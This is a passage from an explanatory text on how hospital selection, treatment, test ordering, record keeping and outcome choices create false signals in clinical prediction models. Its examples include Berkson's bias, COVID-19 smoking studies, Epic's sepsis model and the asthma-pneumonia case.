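Asthma and severity are unrelated among all 2,000 people with pneumonia. But patients without asthma usually had to be severely ill to be admitted, so inpatients with asthma tend to be less ill than other inpatients, and therefore less likely to die.

Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, give a formula for the size of the distortion when a feature and an outcome both affect entry into the data. It uses an *odds ratio*, the odds of the outcome in people with the feature divided by the odds in people without it, so that 1 means no association. If the two are unrelated in the population, the odds ratio in the sample will be:

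false odds ratio = (p_neither × p_both)/(p_feature × p_outcome)

Each p is the chance of entering the data for people with neither the feature nor the outcome, both, only the feature, or only the outcome. For diabetes and cholecystitis in the invented town, the ratio is about 0.38. If the feature has no effect on entry, the ratio is 1 and there is no distortion, however strongly the outcome affects entry.

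### How much does it matter in practice?

Berkson's argument had little direct evidence for three decades, until *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, by Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues, tested it on household surveys that recorded people's illnesses whether or not they had been in hospital. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, gives two of the comparisons. Among all 2,784 people interviewed, respiratory disease had almost no association with diseases of the bones and joints (odds ratio 1.06). Among the 257 who had been in hospital during the previous six months, the odds ratio was 4.06. For allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue, the odds ratio fell from 1.89 in the whole sample to 0.37 among the hospital patients, so an apparent risk factor looked protective.

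The counts behind these figures are very small. Only five hospital patients had both respiratory and bone or joint disease, and only one had both fatigue and an allergic or metabolic disease. If one more of the allergic or metabolic patients had reported fatigue, the odds ratio would have been about 0.77 instead of 0.37. The surveys make it plausible that hospital admission can distort associations in either direction, but they are poor evidence of how large the distortion usually is.

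Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes another reversal, from research on malaria and salmonella infections in children. Malaria appeared to protect against salmonella when the researchers compared children who had salmonella with uninfected children (odds ratio 0.4), but it appeared to be a risk factor when the comparison group was children with other bacterial infections (odds ratio 1.9). Malaria itself brings children to hospital, so the result depended on which other patients were in the comparison group.

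Snoep, Morabia and colleagues (2014), in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy*, review the history of opinions about the bias, including the view that it has had very little impact, if any. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* distinguishes the bias caused by combining rates of hospitalisation from the effect of doctors' referral decisions, and suggests the decisions may matter more. The asthma example depends on decisions of that kind, because doctors apply a different standard to one group rather than just admitting people who have two reasons to be in hospital.

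Berkson himself used the argument against hospital studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. According to Morabia and Abel (2002), epidemiologists later turned such criticisms into core concepts of their field. The formula shows why the objection was weak in this case. Selection could create a false harmful association only if smoking raised the chance of admission proportionally more in people with lung cancer than in people without it. Most people with lung cancer need hospital care whether or not they smoke, which leaves little room for that. If smoking mainly brings people to hospital with other diseases, selection makes its link with lung cancer look weaker than it is. Adding a third disease can turn a negative hospital correlation into a positive one, as *Beyond Berkson* (2025) shows, but studies that followed people outside hospital also found that smokers got lung cancer far more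 often.

Obesity makes heart failure more likely, yet among people who have heart failure, obese patients tend to live longer than thinner ones. This *obesity paradox* is still in dispute. One explanation is selection. Heart failure has several causes, and a thin patient's is more likely to be something other than obesity. If those other causes are deadlier, obesity will look protective among patients. Griffith and colleagues describe the same pattern, called *index event bias*, in studies of people who have an infection.

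Sceptics doubt that this effect is large enough to explain the pattern. Suppose another cause of heart failure doubles the risk of death from 10% to 20%, and that 60% of thin patients have it but only 30% of obese patients do. If obesity itself had no effect, the death rates would be 16% and 13%. Selection that strong could hide the harm from obesity only if obesity raised the risk of death by no more than about 23%. Other explanations don't involve selection. Severe illness makes people lose weight, which would make thinness look dangerous, and some researchers think that reserves of fat help patients survive a long illness.

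### Smoking, asthma and COVID-19

Many COVID-19 studies used data that included people only because they were ill or had been tested. Griffith and colleagues describe a simplified version of British testing before late April 2020, in which only frontline health workers and people sick enough for hospital were tested. Health workers would then appear to have milder disease than everyone else, even if their exposure at work made them sicker on average. Testing distorts the data here in the same way that admission does in the asthma example.

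Griffith and colleagues examined how people tested for COVID-19 differed from other participants in UK Biobank, a long-running study of volunteers. Of its 486,967 participants, 1,410 had COVID-19 test data. The researchers checked 2,556 characteristics and found that 811 (32%) were associated with having been tested, including frailty, blood pressure, medication and air pollution. Any of these could appear to affect the risk of infection only because it affected who got tested. The 811 associations with infection would not necessarily all be false, since the distortion also depends on how infection affected testing.

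Smoking became the best-known example. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Hospitalised Current Smokers and COVID-19* pooled 18 studies from China, the US and Italy, and compared the share of smokers among COVID-19 inpatients with each country's smoking rate. In the US, only 2.3% of the patients smoked. Across the studies, smokers' odds of being in hospital were 0.18 times those of non-smokers.

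Griffith and colleagues tested whether selection could make smoking appear to protect against infection, as it had in an early report. They assumed that smoking had no effect on infection and that smokers made up 27% of the population but only 5% of the sample. They then varied how strongly infection affected entry into the sample. In 40% of the combinations they tried, smoking appeared to at least double or at least halve the odds of infection. This shows that selection alone could have produced a large association, but the 40% isn't the probability that the reported association was false, because it depends on the range of values they chose.

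Testing the claim requires data on people who never went to hospital. *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19* (Gao, Aveyard and colleagues, 2022) used the family-doctor records of 7,869,534 adults in England, linked to hospital records and death certificates for January to April 2020. The sample didn't depend on admission or testing, but smokers still had lower rates of hospital admission for COVID-19 than people who had never smoked. The rate was 36% lower for those smoking fewer than 10 cigarettes a day, 51% lower for those smoking 10 to 19, and 39% lower for those smoking 20 or more. The lightest smokers also had a 21% lower rate of death from COVID-19. Smokers' death rate from all causes was 42% higher.

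So studying only hospital patients can't be the whole explanation, but poor records might be part of it. Berlin and Thomas (2020), in *Does Smoking Protect against Being Hospitalized for COVID-19?*, objected that hospitals record smoking badly and that none of the studies in the review had verified it with a biochemical test. *Association of smoking status with hospitalisation for COVID-19* compared electronic records with doctors' notes at one London hospital trust. The electronic record was wrong for 13.5% of 446 COVID-19 patients, and for 79.6% of 211 patients who had been in hospital with other respiratory viruses a year earlier. Errors that differ so much between groups can easily create a false association. But Gao and colleagues used smoking status that family doctors had recorded before the patients fell ill, so hospital recording errors don't explain their result.

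Other studies outside hospital suggest that smoking increases the risk of severe COVID-19. *Cigarette smoking and risk of severe infectious respiratory diseases in UK adults* followed 264,748 UK Biobank participants without certain earlier diseases and found a 27% higher rate of severe COVID-19 in current smokers, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1% lower to 64% higher. *Smoking is significantly associated with increased risk of COVID-19* (Rosoff, Yoo and Lohoff, 2021) used genetic variants linked to smoking as an instrumental variable, the method that Valley and colleagues applied to distance from hospital. It estimated that a genetic tendency to smoke multiplied the odds of hospitalisation for COVID-19 by 3.49 (95% confidence interval 2.23 to 5.44). Genetic studies avoid many differences in lifestyle between smokers and non-smokers, but they often rely on volunteers, who aren't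 a random sample either. The evidence on smoking remains contradictory, and selection probably explains only part of the apparent protection.

Patients with asthma had a smaller apparent advantage in COVID-19. The seven pooled hospital studies in the previous section were compatible with a moderate advantage or none. Gao and colleagues' counts show how the choice of denominator affects the comparison, although they did not set out to study asthma.

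| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1,090,028 | 6,779,506 |
| COVID-19 hospital admissions | 2,266 (0.21%) | 11,987 (0.18%) |
| COVID-19 deaths | 762 (0.070%) | 5,055 (0.075%) |
| Deaths per 100 admissions | 34 | 42 |

Adults with asthma died of COVID-19 only about 6% less often than other adults, but they had about 20% fewer deaths per admission because they were admitted more often. A lower threshold for admitting asthmatic patients would produce this pattern, but a difference in age would too, since these figures are unadjusted and COVID-19 was far deadlier in old people. The deaths also include people who died outside hospital, so the last row is not a hospital death rate.

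### Telling selection from masking

Selection and masking by treatment can produce the same death rates among inpatients, though they differ in other ways. Suppose hospitals in the pneumonia example instead admit both groups at the same rates, 20% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones, but give asthmatic inpatients extra care that prevents 40% of their deaths. The recorded death rate for asthmatic inpatients is again 10.1%.

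| | Without asthma | With asthma, if selection is the cause | With asthma, if masking is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate among inpatients | 13.9% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Inpatients who are severely ill on arrival | 66% | 34% | 66% |
| Death rate, mild / severe inpatients | 2% / 20% | 3% / 24% | 1.8% / 14.4% |
| Cases never admitted | 590 | 155 | 590 |
| Death rate among those never admitted | 2.9% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
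| Death rate among all cases | 7.4% | 9.3% | 6.5% |

If selection is the cause, asthmatic patients are less ill on arrival than other inpatients, but do worse at equal severity. If masking is the cause, they arrive just as ill as other inpatients and do better at equal severity. Researchers have to measure severity before treatment starts, because a day of effective care also makes patients look less ill.

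The death rate among people who were never admitted can't separate the two explanations alone, because asthma looks dangerous in that group under both. The explanations differ in how many people stayed at home. Under selection, few mild asthmatic cases remain outside hospital, and asthma looks harmful again once researchers count every case. Under masking, asthma still looks protective in the full count because the extra care saved lives. If a hospital both admits asthmatic patients more readily and treats them more intensively, the figures will fall somewhere between the two.

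Hospital records can supply the severity comparison but not the full count. Berkson saw no ready way to correct the bias using hospital data alone. In a passage Sackett quotes, he wrote that the data needed for a correction would themselves answer the original question.

There is little evidence on whether doctors admit milder cases of pneumonia when the patient has asthma. In the British influenza cohort, patients with asthma needed oxygen on arrival more often than other patients, which doesn't suggest that doctors were admitting milder cases. But asthma itself can lower blood oxygen, so needing oxygen may not indicate the same severity of infection in both groups. The pneumonia project's main dataset contained only inpatients, so it cannot show how many asthmatic patients doctors sent home.

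## How test ordering, record keeping and outcome definitions add false signals

A hospital record depends on staff decisions as well as on how ill the patient is. Doctors decide which tests to run, staff decide what to write down and when, and developers choose which event their model will predict. Any of these decisions can make a dangerous condition look safe, even if hospitals admit and treat everyone alike.

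### What a test order reveals

Doctors often order a test because they suspect that something is wrong, so a missing result can mean that nobody was worried. This is called *informative missingness*. Let O be the true value of a measurement, and let S be 1 if anyone measured it and 0 if nobody did. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, define missingness as informative if P(O | S = 1) differs from P(O | S = 0), meaning that the true values are distributed differently in tested and untested patients. S can then help to predict the outcome even if the model never sees O.

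Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to study whether having any of 272 common laboratory tests was associated with survival three years later. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, simply having had the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these and less likely to die for the other 22. The 22 included cholesterol tests and a screening test for prostate cancer, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

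The time of a test can predict survival better than its result. The table shows three-year survival for patients who had a white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection.

| Result | When the test took place | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
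| Abnormally low | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal result at 4 pm, because doctors mostly see very sick people in the middle of the night. Doctors also rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are worried. Early-morning tests are more common among inpatients, but this explained only part of the pattern.

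Agniel and colleagues then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of that type. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction of survival from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of those tests (68%). Much of this advantage came from the gap between tests. When the models had only one test per patient, and so no gap, the best single predictor was the result for 126 of 248 tests and the hour or day for 118. The models were also deliberately simple and used one type of test at a time, so the study doesn't show that timing would predict survival better than results in a model with access to the whole record.

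A model trained on completed records may learn that a missing test result goes with low risk, because doctors had assessed those patients and seen no reason for the test. At triage, most tests haven't happened yet, so a new patient's result is missing because no doctor has assessed them. The model may therefore underestimate that patient's risk.

Leaving out patients with incomplete records doesn't solve the problem, because a rule that keeps only patients with plenty of data will favour sick ones. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with life-threatening disease (class 4 on a standard scale of fitness for surgery) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in the healthiest class.

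Filling the gaps with estimated values doesn't fully remove the information in the pattern of measurement either. The system in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate model to estimate missing laboratory values. The researchers acknowledge that the prediction model still had partial access to the pattern of measurement, and they ran control analyses to find out how much that pattern contributed.

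Uneven testing can also mislead researchers about how the body works. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, researchers at first attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

### Do the models know more than the doctors?

A model that relies on test orders can predict well without giving doctors any new information. For example, doctors order a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, when they suspect a heart attack. A model could predict heart attacks quite accurately from the order alone, but the doctor who placed the order already suspected one.

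Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) studied how well a model can predict from doctors' actions alone. *Behind the paper*, a companion post to their study, describes models built from hospital charges, which list what staff did and used but not test results. The only other inputs were demographic details and provider information. The data covered nearly 43 million stays at 973 American hospitals. With about 120 features per stay, the models reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a prolonged stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. The post describes these results as close to those of published models that used full electronic records, with about 217,000 features per patient.

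The comparison is indirect because the published models used other data. Charges also partly reflect illness, since sicker patients need more care, so a high AUC does not prove that doctors already knew who would die. The models did considerably worse among patients with a diagnosed heart attack. The post takes this as a sign that they had depended on clues to what doctors suspected. That may be right, but patients with the same diagnosis are also more alike, which would make them harder for any model to rank. The post recommends that developers use predictions from doctors' behaviour as a baseline and check whether a new model can beat it, and this advice holds under either explanation.

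### Zeros with two meanings

Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that MediQual's database, which supplied the pneumonia project's main dataset, stored a zero both for normal findings and for findings the chart didn't mention. Nobody could tell afterwards whether a zero meant a normal finding or missing information.

For example, Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of the patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. They noticed this only because their model's curve for heart rate had an odd shape. The model had no data for the range in which most people's heart rates fall, so it was unclear what risk it should predict there.

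This kind of coding can cause errors once a hospital supplies actual measurements. Suppose a developer gave heart rate a single weight, as a simple logistic regression would. In the training data, patients with a normal rate of 75 had a value of zero, so they received no extra risk. A new patient whose rate is entered as 75 would receive half as much extra risk as a patient with a rate of 150.

The zeros also make it hard to tell why a feature lowers predicted risk. In the 2015 model, predicted risk was lower for patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys are failing. Caruana and colleagues suggested that doctors tend not to order this test for patients who appear healthy. But the 1997 coding counted any value up to 29 as normal, so the zeros should also include patients whose test result was normal. The lower predicted risk could come from informative missingness,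 healthy kidneys, or both.

Asthma was coded the same way, so a zero meant either that the patient did not have asthma or that the chart didn't mention it. This would matter most if staff wrote less about patients who died, and evidence from another hospital suggests they sometimes do.

Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, tried to reproduce a pneumonia severity index from electronic records at a New York hospital. The index sorts patients into five classes, and class I, the healthiest, contains people under 50 who have none of the other illnesses or abnormal physical findings on a set list. Among 18,715 apparent pneumonia cases, patients in class I died almost twice as often as those in class II.

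A manual review found that many of the patients did not have pneumonia, and that many in class I belonged in class III or higher. Some patients with severe pneumonia had died in the emergency department, where staff had spent little time documenting symptoms, so their records made them look healthy apart from the death. Hripcsak and colleagues then required a diagnosis code for pneumonia and, for inpatients, a discharge summary. This left 1,935 cases, whose death rates did not differ significantly from those in the original study of the index. The death rate in the most severe class was now somewhat lower than in the original study, though, perhaps because the stricter rules had removed some of the sickest patients.

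Gaps of this kind could have made asthma look protective in the pneumonia project even if treatment and admission had played no part. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have asthma, and 11% die whether or not they have it. Staff fail to record asthma for 30% of the asthmatic patients who die, but for only 10% of those who survive. The records then show 878 patients with asthma, of whom 77 died (8.8%), and 9,122 without it, of whom 1,023 died (11.2%). There is no direct evidence that this happened in the project. MediQual employed trained staff to review the charts, but they could only record what somebody had written down.

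### Findings from after the decision

A triage model should use only what doctors know when they make the decision. Lasko and colleagues use the term *information leak* for information in the training data that would not exist when someone uses the model. Cooper and colleagues described their 1997 models as predicting death from findings at initial presentation, but the database recorded each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. Some of those findings must have come after treatment started.

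A model trained on each patient's worst readings from the first two days would tend to underestimate risk if a hospital gave it first readings instead, because a first reading can't be more abnormal than the worst one. Its accuracy on the test data may also overstate how well it would work at triage, because the inputs for a patient who died on the third day could include signs of the final decline.

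Close monitoring also makes patients look sicker in their records. Suppose each heart-rate reading has a 1% chance of being above the normal range, independently of the others. A ward patient with six readings in 48 hours has about a 6% chance of at least one abnormal value. An equally ill patient in intensive care, with hourly readings, has a 38% chance. If asthmatic patients were mostly in intensive care, a model would predict more deaths among them than occurred, and training could correct for this by giving asthma a negative weight. Early treatment has the opposite effect, since oxygen and fluids can keep a patient's readings from getting worse. It is unclear which effect was larger in the pneumonia data. Neither affected the project's second dataset, because Cooper and colleagues used the first vital signs and laboratory results available to doctors.

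### Sepsis alerts before and after treatment

Sepsis prediction models show how much late information can inflate a model's accuracy. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested a model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, that calculates a risk score every 20 minutes during a hospital stay. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is) before the patient met the formal sepsis criteria.

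Kamran and colleagues took the highest score from each stay and changed only the point at which they stopped counting scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Flagged stays that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

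Epic's sepsis model did no better than guessing before doctors had acted. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's data reflect doctors' own suspicion of sepsis, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. An Epic spokesperson told the magazine that several organisations had studied the model in clinical settings with other workflows and published on its benefits for patients.

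The value of 0.47 probably makes the model look somewhat worse than it was. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while those without it typically stayed for more than three days. Patients without sepsis could therefore be scored many more times, giving them more chances of a high score. Kamran and colleagues added analyses that adjusted for the amount of data, but the table shows the unadjusted figures.

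*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* suggests that late warnings were also common in practice. It covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the alerts came at or after the onset of sepsis.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model seems to depend much less on doctors' actions. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scores made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for scores made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The original version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for scores made before patients met the criteria. Wong and colleagues list the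 original version's use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons it performed poorly.

These results are encouraging, but they don't mean that a single score from the new version is reliable. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the new version had an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. A doctor sees the current score and can't know whether it will be the patient's highest.

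The result also depends on which order researchers take as the first sign of suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested one model against three definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition, counting only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but counting only those from before the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75.

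### The drain in the X-ray

Signs of treatment can also appear in images. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. Most of the X-rays with a collapsed lung in this dataset also showed a drain.

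The model detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 when the patient had a drain and 0.77 when they didn't. It was less accurate for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The overall figure hid this because most of the collapsed lungs in the data had been treated. An X-ray may also show which hospital took it, a problem covered in a later section.

### Which event counts as a bad outcome?

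Even with perfect measurements taken at the right time, developers must still choose which outcome to predict. The pneumonia project's first dataset counted transferred patients as alive, and the project excluded patients who had arrived from another acute hospital. A patient who died after being transferred to another acute hospital was therefore counted as a survivor, because the data included only the first hospital's record.

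If a hospital doesn't record deaths after transfer, a condition that often leads to a transfer can look safe. Suppose 15% of patients with some condition die, compared with 11% of other patients. Hospitals transfer 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, and 30% of the transferred patients in each group die after they leave. The recorded death rate is then 9% for patients with the condition and 10.4% for the others. Unrecorded deaths at home soon after discharge can have the same effect.

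The second dataset closed this gap by following patients for 30 days, wherever they were. But the researchers enrolled only 2,287 of 4,002 eligible patients and required consent to interviews. The sickest patients may have been less able to consent, in which case the data would understate the danger of their conditions.

Adding intensive care admission to the outcome changes what the model predicts. The table uses the first invented hospital again, where doctors send 80% of asthmatic patients and 10% of the others to intensive care.

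| Outcome | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| Admission to intensive care | 80% | 10% |
| Death or admission to intensive care | 83.2% | 19.9% |
| Death if every patient stayed on the ward | 16% | 11% |

Asthma looks protective if the outcome is death, but eight times as dangerous if the outcome is intensive care. The actual difference in danger on the ward is 16% against 11%, which neither result reflects. The combined outcome in the third row mainly reflects which patients doctors send to intensive care.

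The 2005 paper's definition of a "dire outcome" reduced this problem by leaving out precautionary admissions to intensive care. That works only if staff recorded the reason for admission accurately and applied the same standard to everyone. If doctors were quicker to diagnose respiratory failure in patients with asthma, asthma would still look more dangerous than it is.

The definition of sepsis in hospital data depends partly on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if there were signs of organ failure and doctors had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If doctors miss an infection, the patient counts as free of sepsis. A group whose infections doctors often miss will therefore look low-risk, and even a model that predicts this outcome perfectly will miss the same patients.

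### Admission and cost as stand-ins for need

Some emergency triage models predict whether a patient will be admitted. Admission is a convenient outcome because hospitals record it for every patient within hours, whereas deaths are rare and can occur weeks later. But admission is also the decision the model is supposed to help with. The model learns which patients doctors admitted in the past, and it would get a perfect score by matching all of their decisions, including any mistakes.

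In the previous section's invented example, doctors admit 84.5% of people with asthma who catch pneumonia and 41% of the others. A model trained to predict admission would learn that asthma roughly doubles the chance of being admitted, although asthma raises the true risk of death by only about a quarter.

A model that predicts admission errs on the side of caution for asthma, but it dangerously underestimates the risk for patients whom doctors wrongly send home. If doctors tend to mistake heart attacks in young women for anxiety, the data will contain many young women with chest pain who were not admitted. A model trained on those decisions will give the next young woman with chest pain a low priority.

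Using cost to measure health need can similarly make sick patients look healthier than they are. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra support. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted how much their care would cost. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. So Black patients with a given score had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

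This is the reverse of masking by treatment, because receiving less care, which cost less, made Black patients look healthy. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the model's developer to change the predicted outcome to a combination of health and cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

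## Why learning algorithms keep these patterns

Treatment, admission and record keeping can put false signals into hospital data, and ordinary training does not remove them. A learning algorithm adjusts a model to bring its predictions closer to the recorded outcomes. By that standard, the best possible model exactly reproduces risk under current care, even for groups whose risk is low only because of the care they received.

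### The safer prediction scores worse

A *loss function* measures how far predictions are from outcomes, with higher numbers for worse predictions. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is *log loss*. If a model gives a patient a probability p of dying, the log loss is −ln(p) if the patient dies and −ln(1 − p) if the patient survives. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. For a patient who dies, the loss is 0.7 if the model predicted a 50% risk, but 4.6 if it predicted 1%. Training searches for the model with the lowest average loss.

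If a share q of some group dies, and the model predicts p for everyone in it, then:

average log loss = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero only when p equals q. The prediction with the lowest loss is therefore always the recorded death rate.

In the first invented hospital, the recorded death rate for asthmatic patients was 8.3% because most of them went to intensive care, while their risk of death on the ward was 16%. The table shows the average log loss for predicting 8.3% and for predicting 16%.

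| Prediction for every asthmatic patient | Under the hospital's usual care (8.32% die) | If all of them stayed on the ward (16% die) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.32% | 0.287 | 0.471 |
| 16% | 0.312 | 0.440 |

The medically safer prediction scores worse on the hospital's own data. It would score better if everyone stayed on the ward, but the records can't show this directly because most of the asthmatic patients were treated elsewhere. The difference is also easy to overlook because it is so small. If one patient in ten has asthma, predicting 16% for them raises the average loss over all patients by less than 0.003. That is still enough for training to move the prediction towards 8.32%, since nothing in the loss favours the higher figure.

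Other common error measures don't help. Squared error is also lowest at the recorded death rate. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* that absolute error targets the median instead of the mean. When fewer than half of the patients die, the median outcome is survival, so a model minimises absolute error by predicting no risk.

The wrong ranking also gets a higher AUC. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of patients with and without asthma, and a model ranks their risk using asthma alone. Its AUC would be 0.53 if it ranked asthmatic patients as lower risk, and 0.47, which is worse than guessing, if it ranked them as higher risk.

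### Why the usual safeguards miss it

Developers have several defences against *overfitting*, in which a model relies on patterns that occur in the training data only by chance. The asthma association isn't a chance pattern, so these defences don't remove it.

More data only makes the estimate of the recorded rate more precise. With 1,000 asthmatic patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.6% to 10.0%. With 100,000, it runs from 8.1% to 8.5%. Neither interval includes 16%, and the larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain.

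A random test split doesn't expose the problem either, because it puts patients from the same hospitals and years into both the training and test data. Both sets therefore share one *treatment policy*, the written or habitual rule a hospital uses to decide which patients get which care. Asthmatic patients do as well in the test data as in the training data, so the model passes. *Cross-validation* repeats the split several times and averages the results, but Chen and colleagues note that developers who use it are still working towards whatever target they chose beforehand.

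*Regularisation* adds a penalty for large weights, which discourages a model from using weakly supported associations. In a logistic regression with asthma as its only feature, the invented hospital's records would give asthma a weight of −0.24. The penalty can shrink that weight towards zero but cannot make it positive, and the ward risks correspond to a weight of +0.43.

### Deleting asthma leaves the inhaler

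Removing asthma from the inputs may not remove the pattern, because other entries, called *proxies*, can reveal which patients have asthma. Suppose the invented hospital treats 1,000 patients with asthma and 9,000 without. Inhalers are on the medication lists of 90% of the patients with asthma and 5% of the others, and don't themselves affect survival. A model given data on inhalers but not asthma will learn a death rate of 9.0% for patients with an inhaler and 10.3% for the rest.

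Two proxies together can restore almost the whole pattern. If 70% of asthmatic patients and 2% of the others have visited a respiratory clinic, whether or not they have an inhaler, then 99% of patients with both an inhaler and a clinic visit have asthma. Their recorded death rate is 8.3%, the same as if nobody had deleted anything.

Several of the 46 features in the pneumonia data were possible proxies for asthma, including wheezing, chronic lung disease and stridor, a harsh breathing sound caused by a narrowed airway. Caruana and colleagues warn that if developers remove a feature and retrain the model, the graphs for correlated features will change. They don't report how removing asthma affects the graphs for these three, so it is unclear how much of the asthma pattern those features would have reproduced.

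Larger records contain many more proxies. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model to predict readmission within 30 days, using 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. For one patient with a predicted risk of about 93%, the six features that added most to the risk were all drugs, including several used in chemotherapy and one for the nausea it causes. If every cancer diagnosis had been deleted from the data, these drugs would still have been plenty of evidence that the patient had cancer.

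An algorithm can also drop asthma from a model automatically. *Lasso*, a form of regularisation, sets some weights to exactly zero, but Chen and colleagues caution that the features it keeps may be closely correlated with those it drops. Asthma may therefore still influence the predictions even when its weight is zero.

### Simple and complex models

The rule learner, the logistic regression and the 2015 model all learned the asthma pattern, as expected of methods that fit similar records to similar outcomes. They differ mainly in how easy the pattern is to see. It appears as a single rule in the rule learner, a single weight in the logistic regression, and one of 56 components, most of them graphs, in the 2015 model. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and asthma may appear in hundreds of their branches, so there is no single number to read.

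Accuracy doesn't show whether a model has learned the pattern. On the pneumonia data, the AUC was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for the random forest and 0.857 for the 2015 model. Flexible models can make the problem worse because they are better at combining weak proxies into a substitute for a deleted feature. They can also lower the predicted risk for only some asthmatic patients, which a check of the group's average might miss.

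### Is the algorithm at fault?

Machine-learning researchers call a pattern a *shortcut* if it predicts well in the training data but does not reflect the process they want the model to learn, and fails when circumstances change. In an example from Chen and colleagues, if most of the women in a set of training photographs are blond, a model meant to detect hair colour will learn to associate it with gender, and will make mistakes on photographs where that pattern doesn't hold. The chest drain in the X-rays is a medical shortcut. Asthma is a less obvious case because, on the popular explanation, it really did improve survival by leading to better care.

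Lasko and colleagues object to treating shortcuts as cheating. An algorithm has no information about what its developers intended, and cannot distinguish patterns produced by disease from those produced by hospital routine. Human experts also use routine, as when a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why, or a pathologist asks what led to the biopsy. Lasko and colleagues see no reason why a model shouldn't use such information if it can infer it.

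They argue that the pneumonia model correctly estimated risk under current care, and that the mistake was using it to answer a question about care at home. They criticise Caruana and colleagues for proposing to change the asthma term by hand instead of pointing this out.

This defence holds when the routine behind the data will continue and the prediction won't alter it. A hospital estimating how many beds it will need next week should use all available information, including the good survival of asthmatic patients. The defence doesn't hold for triage, where patients predicted to be at low risk could lose the care that produced the low death rate. The comparison with radiologists is also limited, because a radiologist who learns that a scan was routine can disregard the fact that someone ordered it, but a model can do so only if its data distinguish routine orders from those prompted by concern.

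Lasko and colleagues are right that the choice of question is at fault, but a hospital still has to find out which predictions that choice has made unsafe.

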